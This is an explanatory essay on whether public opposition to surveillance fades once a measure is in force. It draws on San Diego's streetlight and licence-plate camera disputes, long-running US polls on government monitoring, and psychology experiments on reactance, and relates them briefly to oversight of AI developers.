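# How public acceptance of monitoring changes over time, and what that means for AI oversight

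## What monitoring infrastructure is, and what it means to accept it

Public acceptance of monitoring is the extent to which people go along with systems that record what they do, such as street cameras, phone-data collection and licence-plate readers. It often changes once a system is running. Loud early opposition may fade within a few years, and it occasionally returns. Some scholars think it fades because people get used to being watched, while others think people learn that their first fears were wrong. Which explanation is right matters for holding the operators of these systems accountable, and therefore for two newer problems: governments using artificial intelligence (AI) to watch citizens, and overseeing AI itself.

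### A street camera network

In 2016, San Diego, California, signed a $30 million contract with a subsidiary of General Electric for sensors in some 4,000 streetlights (Goodman and Paul, 2020, *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance*). Officials talked about energy-saving bulbs and traffic data. The project director told reporters that the cameras were not capturing video at that point, and the City Council approved the deal without asking what the sensors could record or who would control the data.

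San Diego police discovered the streetlight cameras by accident in August 2018, when officers investigating a fatal shooting noticed one at the intersection where it had happened. The footage showed that the dead man had first attacked the suspect with a folding street sign, and prosecutors dropped the homicide charges. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019), police had viewed streetlight video in more than 140 investigations, under an internal policy that limited its use to violent crimes. By the early summer of 2020 they were using it on the Black Lives Matter protests, at least 35 times in five days by Goodman and Paul's account, and in cases as minor as misdemeanour vandalism. That September, after privacy and civil rights groups had campaigned against the network, the city decided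 to deactivate it. But the city apparently could not turn off the cameras without turning off the lights, and the vendor would not fix that until the city had paid what it owed.

Monitoring infrastructure is the equipment, databases and rules that collect information about people or systems continuously, and that an operator can put to new uses. The streetlights are an example. A detective who photographs one suspect's car is monitoring somebody, but he leaves no system running afterwards. The streetlights recorded whoever passed, whether or not anyone was looking, and kept the video for five days. They could also be put to a new use. They contained microphones that nobody had switched on, and a police lieutenant said in 2019 that these could serve a gunshot-detection system if the council agreed.

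Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the ones that justified its introduction. San Diego is a less clear example than it first appears. Goodman and Paul point out that the contract made police use likely from the start, and that anyone who read it could have seen this. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues more generally that room for new functions is a core feature of such systems, so nobody should treat repurposing as an exception.

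Infrastructure also makes it easier to win a vote for more monitoring, even if nobody's opinion about being watched changes. The law professor Eugene Volokh showed how in a 2003 article, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* reprints in part. Suppose a town votes on street cameras whose tapes the police recycle every day. Of the voters, 20% oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras but no face recognition or permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because of the price. The plain cameras pass with 56% (70% of 80%). Cameras with face recognition and an archive would have failed at the outset with 42% (70% of 60%). But once the plain cameras are up, the upgrade costs nothing extra, so nobody objects to the price and the full 60% vote for it. Some voters who opposed face recognition therefore helped bring it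 about by voting for the plain cameras.

Volokh's numbers are invented, and he grants that a different split of opinion might stop the slide. He also says a town could prevent it by buying cameras that won't work with the later software, but the town would have to think of this before it buys.

### Two meanings of "AI oversight"

In August 2023, nearly three years after the switch-off, the council let the police put cameras on 500 streetlights, this time with licence plate readers (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). These readers are cameras that record passing vehicles' plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database. San Diego's came from Flock Safety and relied on AI. The network is therefore "AI oversight" in one sense of the phrase, in which AI watches citizens.

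AI monitoring can also mean monitoring AI systems, their users and their developers. For example, a company may scan what people ask its chatbot for signs of misuse, or an AI developer may give an outside evaluator, called an embedded assessor, continuing access inside the company. This second sense is better called "monitoring of AI", and the first "AI monitoring of citizens". The two overlap when a company monitors its users, because users are also citizens and the company may well use AI to read their messages.

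Street cameras record the public, so the people who get used to the monitoring are the people being monitored. When an assessor monitors an AI developer, the public is an outside observer, and over time it may lose interest in whether anyone is still inspecting.

### Acceptance and its forms

Acceptance means not opposing a measure, for whatever reason. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers endorsement (judging a measure justified after considering it), indifference (not caring about it either way), and resignation (disliking it but not opposing it, because opposition seems useless).

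Suppose a woman who lives on a street with one of these cameras tells a pollster that she doesn't oppose it. The pollster would record the same answer whether she endorsed the camera, was indifferent to it, or was resigned to it. She might endorse it because she has read about the crimes the footage helped to solve and about who may look at it, and thinks the trade is a good one. She might be indifferent because she has walked under it for four years, nothing has come of it, and she had forgotten it was there until the pollster reminded her. That indifference would probably come from habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly without noticeable harm. Or she might be resigned because she hates the camera but concluded, after going to two council meetings about it, that nobody was listening.

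The difference between endorsing the camera, being resigned to it and being indifferent to it shows only when something happens. In a free vote, she would keep the camera if she endorses it and take it down if she is resigned to it, and she may not bother to vote if she is indifferent. If she learns that an officer used the footage to follow someone for private reasons, she may stop endorsing the camera, because her endorsement depended partly on who may look at the footage. If she was resigned, the news only confirms what she thought, and whether she acts depends on whether she thinks it would now do any good.

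Something close to the first case happened in San Diego. Raul Campillo, a council member, had backed the plate readers as a proven tool against serious crime. In November 2026 news broke that the police had allegedly used them to track one of their own officers and a civilian. Campillo withdrew his support, which he said had "never been unconditional". The quotation comes from *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the broadcaster KPBS, reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that opposes the cameras. People who endorse monitoring conditionally can still hold its operator to account, which is harder for people who are indifferent or resigned to it.

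### The argument and its premises

Normalization is the process by which people come to treat as ordinary a practice they once thought exceptional. Laid out in steps, the common worry about it runs like this:

1. Opposition to a new monitoring measure falls after the measure comes into force.
2. It falls because people adapt, not because they have judged the measure and agreed with it.
3. Accountability depends on continued opposition or attention.
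4. AI monitoring will follow the same course.

Therefore, if safeguards are missing at the start, nobody will add them later.

Accountability here means an operator's duty to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that legislators and operators add safeguards only under pressure.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) make the strongest case for the first two premises in *Privacy Nicks*. They distinguish "chops", new uses of technology that carry a significant and immediate risk of privacy harm, from "nicks", such as doorbell cameras, which expose people a little more at low or negligible immediate risk. Lawmakers react to chops but let nicks pass. People get used to the nicks, and "with acclimation comes resignation". American privacy law bases its thresholds largely on what people expect,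 so it permits more as people get used to more exposure. *Privacy Nicks* concludes that "we are on track to tolerate everything".

Hartzog and colleagues don't distinguish acclimation to monitoring from resignation to it. People who have acclimated no longer mind being monitored, while people who are resigned still mind but have given up objecting. A resigned public can therefore start objecting again, whereas a habituated one has less reason to.

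### The "privacy panic cycle"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, looks at much the same history and draws the opposite lesson. ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, describes how public fear of a new technology tends to rise and fall. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people have encountered the technology and few worry. Privacy advocates then raise the alarm, and in "Rising Panic" the press and policymakers amplify it until fear peaks. In "Deflating Fears", people start to use the technology and see its benefits. By "Moving On", most of the public no longer believes the warnings. The examples in ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015) include the first portable camera, the transistor and radio-frequency identification tags.

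A fear is partly a prediction, so it is reasonable to stop worrying when the prediction fails. If advocates warn that a device will end private life, and ten years later private life goes on, people who stop worrying have learned something. Castro and McQuinn argue that one reason these predictions fail is that social norms discourage many uses that are technically possible. They also argue that false alarms do harm, and partly blame privacy fears for delays to smart meters and electronic identification in the United States. So they want policymakers to step in when harm is clear, but not when it is hypothetical.

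Two cases in San Diego give this view some support. Streetlight footage cleared a man of a homicide charge and later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune article. A resident who dropped her objections after learning of those cases would not simply have become used to the cameras.

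Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who shares most of ITIF's outlook, objected in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015) that Castro and McQuinn never specify what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without that threshold, the only way to tell a panic from a correct warning is to wait for the outcome. ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) reports that panellists at the study's launch agreed that government uses of technology call for more care than private ones. That is a very large exception for street cameras. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use Google Glass, the head-mounted computer, because of privacy concerns, and they were free not to buy it, but people in San Diego could not opt out of the city's streetlight cameras.

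Hartzog and colleagues and ITIF therefore agree on premise 1, and both cite the camera as something people once resisted and now carry in their pockets. They disagree on premise 2. Both also rely mostly on technologies that lasted, which weakens their arguments because a technology that the public drove out for good seldom appears in a history of fading concern.

### What would count against each premise

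Premise 1 would be in doubt if researchers asked the same population the same question before a measure and some years after it, and found that opposition had held steady or risen. Comparing different surveys gives much weaker evidence. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* infers falling concern about workplace cameras from such a comparison, and acknowledges that the surveys used different methods. San Diego is a difficult case for the premise, because opposition there grew only years after the cameras went up, once residents knew about them. This fits the early stages of ITIF's cycle, but ten years on the city has not reached the later ones. San Diego may also be unusual; The Nation observes that few American cities have been as consumed by arguments over surveillance.

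Premise 2 needs evidence about people's reasons. It would be less plausible if concern fell mainly among people who could describe what a system does, or fell faster where the operator had strict rules and good results to show. If concern fell just as fast under careless operators as under careful ones, adaptation would be the better explanation. Some early opposition may also be reactance, the urge to resist a measure because it threatens a freedom one has, which could subside without people judging the measure either way. Volokh describes an intermediate case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, arguing that people may infer from a rule's existence that its justification is probably sound. Someone who reasons like this has a reason for going along, but she has not endorsed the measure, because she has not considered the measure itself.

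Premise 3 would be false if police-patrol oversight, which inspects on its own schedule whether or not anyone complains, kept finding faults and imposing penalties through years of public silence. The premise would gain support if only fire-alarm oversight worked, the kind that acts when affected people or outsiders complain. The evidence from San Diego is mixed, because a standing procedure let the council cancel its plate readers, but the council had the votes to do so because of a scandal. An ordinance adopted in 2022 requires a yearly review at which the council can cancel a surveillance technology, and at the review on 16 November 2026 the council voted 7-0 to stop using the plate readers. But a majority had voted to continue only five months earlier, and the council president had brought the review forward from December because of the tracking allegations.

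Premise 4 is a forecast, so the evidence on it is the most recent. It would fail for AI monitoring of citizens if people became more opposed as they encountered more of it. It could also fail if people never noticed the systems, because they can't get used to something they haven't encountered, and discovering it would come as a shock, as it did with the streetlights. New uses make the forecast harder, because they may revive old opposition or go unnoticed because people already accept an earlier use. In April 2026, Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* (2026) reported an agreement that drew attention to one such use, Nova, a Flock product that connects people and their personal information through plate data. The comparison is even looser for the monitoring of AI developers, because they are companies with lawyers and may keep objecting for as long as the inspections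 last.

San Diego passed its ordinance six years after the streetlight contract, which shows that safeguards can come late and that the conclusion has exceptions. It may still be true that late safeguards are rare, that they arrive only after a revolt, or that they come with an expansion of the system. San Diego gives some support to the last possibility. Its first network erased unused video after five days. The City of San Diego's *Streetlights Surveillance Use Policy*, written for the second network, requires a record of everyone who opens a downloaded video but lets the police keep unused video for fifteen days.

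## What repeated surveys show about attitudes over time

American pollsters have asked about government surveillance for half a century, and a few of their questions stayed the same for years. On those questions, Americans mostly became less willing to accept government monitoring over time, with some exceptions, and Republicans and Democrats swapped positions. These results help test the first premise of the common worry about normalization, which is that opposition to a monitoring measure falls after the measure takes effect. Most of the pollsters' questions can't be used to test this because each pollster asked something slightly different.

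### How surveys measure change

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of the same population the same question each time. Suppose 60% of adults oppose street cameras in one year and 50% oppose them four years later. Sampling error aside, opposition has fallen by ten points, but the surveys don't show whose views changed. Perhaps 10% of adults stopped opposing the cameras, or 25% did while another 15% began to oppose them. Or perhaps some older opponents died and were replaced by young people who grew up with cameras and don't oppose them.

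A panel study could separate these possibilities, because it interviews the same people again. It could also show whether the people who came to accept the cameras had learned anything about them between interviews, which matters for the second premise (that people adapt rather than agree). But some people drop out, and those who stay may think harder about cameras because they are asked about them repeatedly. Polling firms also use the word "panel" for their standing pool of respondents, but a firm that draws a new sample from its pool each time is still running a repeated cross-section.

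In a recall question, respondents compare their current attitude with an earlier one, for example by saying whether they are more comfortable with cameras than they were five years ago. This takes only one survey, but it doesn't measure the earlier attitude. A woman who has stopped noticing cameras might say that she has grown more comfortable with them, even if they never bothered her. Some respondents are also too young to remember the earlier period. In 2025 the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether government surveillance had increased over the past 25 years, a period that began before the youngest respondents were born. Of adults under 45, 67% said yes, compared with 87% of older adults.

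### How big a change two polls can detect

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support street cameras, and 50% do. A year later she asks another 1,000, and 46% do. Has support fallen?

For a single poll of n people in which a share p say yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, that is 3.1 points. The two polls' errors are independent, so the margin on the difference is √(3.1² + 3.1²) = 4.4 points. The 4-point drop is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance.

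The 4.4-point figure overstates how well the method detects change. If support really fell by that much, a pollster would miss it about half the time because the measured drop would be too small to count. The fall has to be about 6.3 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. AP-NORC (2023), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, gives a margin of error of 4.0 points for a poll of 1,081 adults, where the formula gives 3.0. The margin on the difference between two such polls is 5.7 points, and a pollster has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 8 points. If support for a measure fell by five points between the polls, the pollster would miss it more often than not, so a finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence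 that attitudes have stayed the same.

### Why the wording has to stay the same

A survey's margin of error covers only random sampling error. Changes in question wording can distort the results more, as *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts* shows. Corning and Singer wrote this review for the US National Research Council in 2008, drawing on more than 100 national surveys, nearly all from the five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

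In August 2002, the Pew Research Center asked half its sample about letting the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails", and 22% were in favour. The other half heard the same question without the word "your", and 33% were in favour. Pew repeated the experiment in December 2006 and got 22% and 34%. Removing "your" raised support by 11 or 12 points, while support for each version changed by at most one point between the two surveys.

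In May 2006, the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Four polls that month put approval of the program at 43%, 51%, 52% and 63%. Gallup, which found the lowest approval, stressed the size of the database and mentioned terrorism only once, at the start of a long question. ABC News and the Washington Post, which found the highest, mentioned terrorism twice and told respondents that nobody was listening to the calls. Treating one of these polls as the "before" and another as the "after" could suggest a large fall or rise in support, depending on which polls were chosen.

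Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of American opinion on surveillance, compares answers to different questions throughout. It cites a 1974 poll in which 63% supported federal wiretapping, a 1982 poll in which 50% opposed loosening the limits on FBI wiretaps, and a 1995 poll in which 58% thought more surveillance against terrorism would be excessive. It concludes that opinion has swung back and forth. That may well be true, but these results would look like a swing even if nobody had changed their mind.

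### Falling support for government monitoring

Between September 2001 and July 2006, the polling firm Harris asked up to eight times, using the same wording, whether people favoured a list of new powers for investigating suspected terrorists. In June 2005, support for every power still on the list was lower than in the first round. Support fell from 54% to 37% for expanded monitoring of mobile phones and email, from 81% to 62% for closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions, and from 63% to 59% for expanded camera surveillance.

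Part of this decline, which looks like the opposite of premise 1, is people calming down after the attacks. Harris did its first interviews on 19–24 September 2001, when almost any security measure would have been popular. For one question, Corning and Singer had a figure from before the attacks. In May 2001, 33% of Americans were willing to give up some of their personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism. After the attacks 71% were, and by May 2006 it was 54%, which was 17 points below the peak but 21 points above the level before the attacks. Corning and Singer think the attacks may have permanently changed how firmly Americans insist on their customary freedoms.

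The Harris questions also changed meaning, even though their wording stayed the same, because they asked about "expanded" camera surveillance. Someone who welcomed the new cameras of 2002 and thought by 2005 that there were enough would have switched from favouring expansion to opposing it, without objecting to any existing camera. So the series measures support for more monitoring, which can fall while people get used to the monitoring already in place.

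Still, one result doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply get used to monitoring that doesn't hurt them. In each of four Harris polls from 2004 to 2006, between 57% and 64% of respondents said anti-terrorism programmes had taken away little or none of their own privacy. These people had noticed no real harm, and their share was about the same at the end as at the start. If habituation were the main reason attitudes changed, support should have grown. Instead it fell until the summer of 2005, probably because the memory of the attacks was also fading.

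AP-NORC's series begins ten years after the September 11 attacks, so it avoids the problem of using opinion just after the attacks as the starting point. The centre asked whether fighting terrorism sometimes requires the government to give up some of people's rights and freedoms, or never does. The share choosing "sometimes" was 64% in 2011, 59% in 2013, 54% in 2015, 54% in 2021 and 48% in March 2023. The decline is convincing only over the whole series. The last drop, from 54% to 48%, just exceeds the margin of error of about 5 points for the difference between those two polls, and the drop from 64% to 59% is within its own margin.

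Some of the fall between 2013 and 2015 may come from a change in survey method. Interviewers telephoned people in 2011 and 2013, and after that AP-NORC used a panel whose members mostly answer online. People may be more willing to say they would make sacrifices against terrorism when talking to a stranger on the phone. The change can't explain the later drop, from 2021 to 2023, because both surveys used the panel.

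The switch matters more for a second set of questions, in which AP-NORC asked about specific kinds of warrantless monitoring. People could say they favoured each one, opposed it, or neither favoured nor opposed it.

| Monitoring without a warrant | Favour, 2011 | Favour, 2023 | Oppose, 2011 | Oppose, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls made outside the US | 49% | 28% | 34% | 44% |
| Emails between people outside the US | 47% | 28% | 30% | 43% |
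| Internet searches, including by US citizens | 48% | 30% | 37% | 48% |
| Emails sent within the US | 30% | 16% | 55% | 62% |
| Phone calls made within the US | 23% | 13% | 65% | 67% |

Support fell by ten points or more on every line of the table, but opposition rose by less, and for domestic phone calls it hardly changed. The rest of the lost supporters ended up at "neither", an answer that became more common after the survey moved online. If acceptance means not opposing a measure, it fell much less than support did, as the right-hand side of the table shows. Opposition still rose, and the move online can't explain all of the rise. Opposition to monitoring internet searches went from 37% in 2011 to 50% in August 2013, and interviewers conducted both surveys by telephone. The second survey came about two months after Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, began to reveal what the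 NSA was collecting.

Airport searches are a better test of whether people get used to monitoring than most of these measures, which are invisible to the people they affect. By 2021 Americans had lived with the searches for almost twenty years. According to AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021), a majority had once approved of random airport searches involving full-body scans or pat-downs, but only 44% still did. Most people still supported cameras in public places, though fewer than in 2011.

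*Ctrl-Shift* (Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles, 2022) covers a shorter period, from 2019 to 2021, with 6,676 respondents in all. The study repeated two questions about government use of data from a June 2019 Pew survey, word for word, with new samples in the early summers of 2020 and 2021. One was about the government collecting data on all Americans to work out who might be a terrorist threat. The other was about DNA testing companies sharing customers' genetic data with the police to help solve crimes. Respondents could call each practice acceptable or unacceptable, or say they were unsure.

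After adjusting for differences in age, education, race and other factors, the odds of someone accepting the terrorism programme in 2021 were 0.68 times what they had been in 2019. If half of Americans had accepted it in 2019, that ratio would mean about 40% accepted it in 2021. For genetic data the ratio was 0.81, which would lower acceptance from 50% to about 45%.

The comparison's weak point is that the 2019 answers came from Pew's panel and the later ones from a panel run by another company, Cint. Pew recruits its members by post, while Cint also uses online advertisements and frequent-flyer programmes. Goetzen and colleagues acknowledge that this may confound their results. The problem is serious because all the significant overall changes they report are between Pew's sample and one of Cint's. They report none between the two Cint samples, from 2020 and 2021. Either attitudes shifted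 in the first months of the pandemic and then remained stable, or the people in the two panels differ in ways that the adjustments missed.

YouGov's recent polls avoid that problem because both samples come from the same pool of volunteers. YouGov asked Americans whether they would sacrifice more personal privacy if this resulted in less crime and terrorism. In *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025), which covers 1,131 people interviewed around the start of June, 42% said they would. A year later, in *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), which covers 1,003 people, 34% did. The margin of error on the difference is about five and a half points, so the fall is probably real. The share who called the collection of phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion rose from 56% to 59%, which could be chance.

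YouGov also asked whether it was acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of various groups. Acceptance fell between 2025 and 2026 for eleven of the twelve groups on the 2025 list. For politicians it dropped from 66% to 54%, and for suspected terrorists from 84% to 75%. But YouGov had lengthened the list to twenty groups, adding pregnant women, gun owners and people who attend protests, among others. Thinking about the government monitoring pregnant women may have made respondents less accepting of monitoring the other groups.

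In March 2017, 35% of Americans told YouGov they would trade privacy for less crime and terrorism. With this older figure included, the fall from 42% to 34% looks less like a trend. Comparing only the first and last figures, which are nine years apart, would miss the rise and fall between them.

### Where support rose

The Harris figures turned upwards after suicide bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005. Support for expanded camera surveillance rose from 59% in June 2005 to 67% in February 2006 and 70% in July 2006, which was higher than just after 9/11. Corning and Singer suggest that support rose because camera footage had helped identify the bombers. If so, people had learned what cameras are useful for, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thinks this kind of learning explains most declines in privacy fears.

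But the same Harris table gives a reason to doubt that explanation. Support for monitoring mobile phones and email rose even more over those thirteen months, from 37% to 52%, although that kind of monitoring hadn't identified the bombers. Fear of another attack would explain both increases, though the footage may also have raised support for cameras a little. The rise didn't come from people getting used to cameras, because support for more of them had been flat or slightly down for nearly four years before the bombings.

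By contrast, Goetzen and colleagues found that acceptance of two health-related uses of data rose between 2019 and 2021. The odds of accepting a fitness app sharing users' data with medical researchers rose by a factor of 1.25. The odds of accepting a social media company scanning posts for signs of depression, so that it could offer people counselling, doubled. The change of panel affects these results too, but Cint's respondents can't simply be more easy-going, since they were less accepting than Pew's on the government questions. Goetzen and colleagues also cite an Australian study by Biddle and colleagues, whose respondents became less worried over the course of the pandemic about organisations using their personal data.

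Over the same two years, acceptance seems to have fallen for a programme that looks for terrorists and risen for one that looks for depression, so people don't have a single attitude to monitoring that goes up or down. A system that scans everyone's posts for signs of depression is still monitoring infrastructure, and the company that builds it could use it to look for other things. Survey respondents can judge only the purpose named in the question, not any later ones.

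The most direct claim that people are growing comfortable with cameras comes from a survey commissioned by Axis Communications, a camera manufacturer. In the survey, published in July 2026, 58% of US respondents said they were more comfortable with video surveillance than five years earlier. Arries's article about it in the trade magazine Security Today, *Survey Finds Nearly 3 in 5 U.S. Respondents More Comfortable*, doesn't give the sample size or explain how Axis found its respondents.

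The 58% comes from a recall question, so it shows what people in 2026 believe about themselves in 2021. Axis could have measured the change if it had asked people in 2021 how comfortable they were and asked again in 2026. Axis also sells cameras, and shops and schools are more likely to buy them if they think customers and parents won't object. It could choose the questions and decide whether to publish the results. The 58% could still be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a series of repeated surveys like AP-NORC's.

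Other figures from the survey fit badly with the headline. Among respondents from Generation Z, the youngest group, 32% had avoided a place because of video surveillance, compared with 6% of baby boomers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if growing up with cameras made people stop minding them. And 64% of respondents said they would be more comfortable if they knew the cameras were there solely for safety, so much of their comfort seems conditional. These figures share most of the survey's weaknesses, but a camera maker had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

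### Republicans and Democrats swap sides

In AP-NORC's series, the share of Republicans who thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism fell much more than the national average. It dropped from 69% in 2011 to 44% in 2023, while the share of Democrats dropped from 59% to 55%, according to *Democrats and Republicans Are Skeptical of US Spying Practices*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. Most of the national decline therefore came from Republicans. *Civil liberties and security* (2021), from AP-NORC, shows that the Republican figure was still 62% in 2015 and had fallen to 46% by 2021.

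One explanation is that people mind monitoring less when their own party is in charge of it. Goetzen and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to accept the terrorism programme in 2019 and 2020, when Donald Trump was president, and less likely in 2021, after Joe Biden took office. The 2020 and 2021 samples both came from Cint, so the change of panel can't explain the reversal, which makes it a more reliable result than the overall decline. In YouGov's 2025 poll, with Trump president again, 36% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought that collecting phone and internet data was justified, which also fits this explanation.

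That explanation doesn't fit 2011, though, when Barack Obama was president and Republicans were still the more willing party by ten points. The Associated Press story gives another reason: Republican politicians had turned against the FBI and the intelligence agencies, partly over the investigation into the Trump campaign's ties to Russia. If that is right, Republican voters changed their minds about particular agencies, and whether they mind monitoring depends on who they think is doing it. The two explanations are compatible, and polls taken a few years apart can't show how much each contributed.

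If the first explanation is right, a monitoring system that lasts through several presidencies may face about the same amount of opposition under each president, but from different people. A voter who objected under one president stops objecting under the next, although the system hasn't changed. In a national average, this could look like settled public opinion.

### Holding back

People who think they are being watched may also refrain from lawful speech or activity, which is called a chilling effect. In 2026, 25% of Americans told YouGov that they had at some point decided against posting something or sending a message because they worried that the government might be monitoring it, compared with 24% in 2025. The share who thought surveillance made people in general less likely to express political views online was 47% in 2025 and 46% in 2026.

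These figures are steady, but they couldn't have shown much decline in self-censorship because YouGov asked whether people had *ever* held back. Someone who censored herself once in 2013 and has posted freely since would still answer yes. A question about the past month would better show whether people relax over time. YouGov also didn't ask what the messages were, so some may have been unlawful.

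This result affects how to read the other polls. Of the people interviewed in 2025, 33% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans had held something back. Some of them presumably kept quiet about the government or about surveillance. An official who judges public acceptance by the number of complaints would count these people as content.

### Why the polls don't settle premise 1

The polls show a decline in support for government monitoring, a rise after an attack or for health purposes, and a partisan reversal. None of these patterns shows that opposition generally fades. Sharp changes usually came near an event such as a bombing, a leak or a change of president, and how long a measure had been in force seems to have mattered much less.

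That doesn't refute premise 1, which concerns particular measures, because almost all of these questions are about powers in general. Corning and Singer found that people defend civil liberties more firmly in the abstract than when someone proposes a specific measure against a specific threat. A man could tell AP-NORC every few years, with growing conviction, that it is never necessary to give up rights, while no longer thinking about the camera at the end of his street. The surveys would record rising opposition even though he had become used to the camera.

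National samples also mix people who live with a measure and people who have never encountered it, so a fall in opposition in the few towns that have a new system would barely register. Questions about one named system, such as police facial recognition in Britain or licence plate readers in American towns, come closer to what the premise describes. The best test would be a survey before and after one such system is introduced, especially if it also covered similar people whom the system doesn't affect. In the American polls, airport searches come closest to being a specific, visible measure, and support for them fell. But AP-NORC first asked about them after they had been routine for years, so its polls would have missed any early drop in opposition.

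## Why opposition falls once a measure is in force

Researchers have surveyed people before and after several measures took effect, including smoking bans, a road charge and a ban on plastic water bottles. People usually objected less once the measure was in force, sometimes within days. Psychologists have several explanations, most of which don't depend on people learning that the measure was a good idea.

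### Reactance, status quo bias and rationalization

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes reactance in four steps. A person believes she is free to do something, something threatens or removes that freedom, she feels an urge to get it back, and she acts on the urge.

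Suppose a woman drives to her sister's house every week, and the town proposes a licence plate reader on the only road there. She had assumed that nobody recorded these visits. She may speak against the proposal at the council meeting, take the bus, or complain that the police chief is prying. She may also start to care more about driving unrecorded, because people often value a freedom more when it is threatened. If nothing works, her urge to resist can give way to resignation.

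Status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, can arise because people give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a driver weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and a new toll would cost her €4 a day but save her time worth €3. Before the toll starts, she counts the cost as 8 and the time saved as 3, so she opposes it. A year later she is used to both the toll and the quicker journey. Abolishing the toll would give her back €4, but she would lose the time, which now counts as 6, so she opposes abolition. Her position has reversed even though she values her money and time exactly as before.

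Rationalization means taking a more favorable view of something one is stuck with, so that one minds it less. An office worker whose employer bans personal calls may decide that he never really needed to make them.

| | Before the measure starts | Once it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | People resist, especially while they think they can still stop it | Resistance lasts until people regain the freedom or give up |
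| Status quo bias | People resist because the measure is a change | People resist repeal, because repeal is now the change |
| Rationalization | People start to see the good side once they are sure it is coming | Approval rises as soon as the measure starts |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thinks people stop worrying because they learn that their fears were wrong. That would also make opposition fall once a measure is in force, but only if the measure turned out well.

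### Smoking bans and imaginary taxes

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) argue in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* that most resistance to such policies is temporary. They use "system-level policies" to mean rules that apply to everyone, such as car bans and vaccine mandates, as opposed to information campaigns.

*Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, describes research that began with existing survey data on smoking bans from 49,674 people in 26 European countries. In 2005 and again in 2006, respondents rated their opposition to smoking bans on a scale from one to four. Belgium, Scotland and Spain were planning to ban smoking in indoor workplaces at the time of the first survey and had done so by the second. Average opposition fell by 17% in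 Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but didn't fall significantly in Spain. If the average had started at 2.5, opposition would have fallen by about 0.4 points in Scotland and 0.15 in Belgium.

The sample is very large, but the before-and-after comparison depends on three countries, and the expected fall in opposition did not appear in one of them, Spain. Granulo and colleagues speculate that Spaniards kept arguing because their ban was partial and more permissive. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) reports that surveys on seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands also showed less resistance after the rules came in, but gives no figures.

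A later study of tobacco rules, *Public support for standardised packaging and policy implementation*, has a better comparison group. It covers the 27 countries of the European Union, some of which required standardised cigarette packets. Between 2017 and 2023, support was more likely to rise in countries with the policy than in those without it, with an adjusted ratio of 1.28 (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). Support rose significantly in four of the countries that had introduced the policy but fell significantly in two. So introducing a policy seems to increase support for it on average, but not in every country.

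Granulo and colleagues then ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 people. They told some participants, chosen at random, that a policy would start in a year, and told others that it had started a year ago. Participants then rated their anger at the government from one to six.

In six experiments, participants who thought a policy was already in force were less angry about it than the others were. The policies were an extra tax on cars, alcohol or meat (719 people in the UK), a vaccine mandate (244 people in the UK), a motorway speed limit (809 Germans) and, in three of the experiments, a ban on commuting by car (2,857 people in the UK). The gap was smaller for the meat tax than for the other two taxes, and it appeared whatever participants thought of vaccination or speed limits in general. Averaged over the experiments, resistance was 16% lower among those who thought the policy was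 in force. That would lower a rating of 4 to about 3.4, so these people were calmer but not necessarily in favour.

The proposed mechanism is attention. Before a policy starts, people think about what they will personally lose, such as the convenience of driving to work. Once it is in force they think less about their own losses and more about what society gains. Granulo and colleagues tested this in the three experiments on car commuting:

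- They asked 600 participants what they were focusing on. Those who read about a future ban focused more on personal losses.
- They had half of another 1,635 participants write about what they might lose. This increased resistance.
- They had half of the remaining 622 read about the benefits to society that the government hoped for. This reduced resistance.

Asking people what they focus on can't show that their focus causes their anger, because anger may instead make people think more about their losses. The other two experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed what participants thought about and resistance changed with it.

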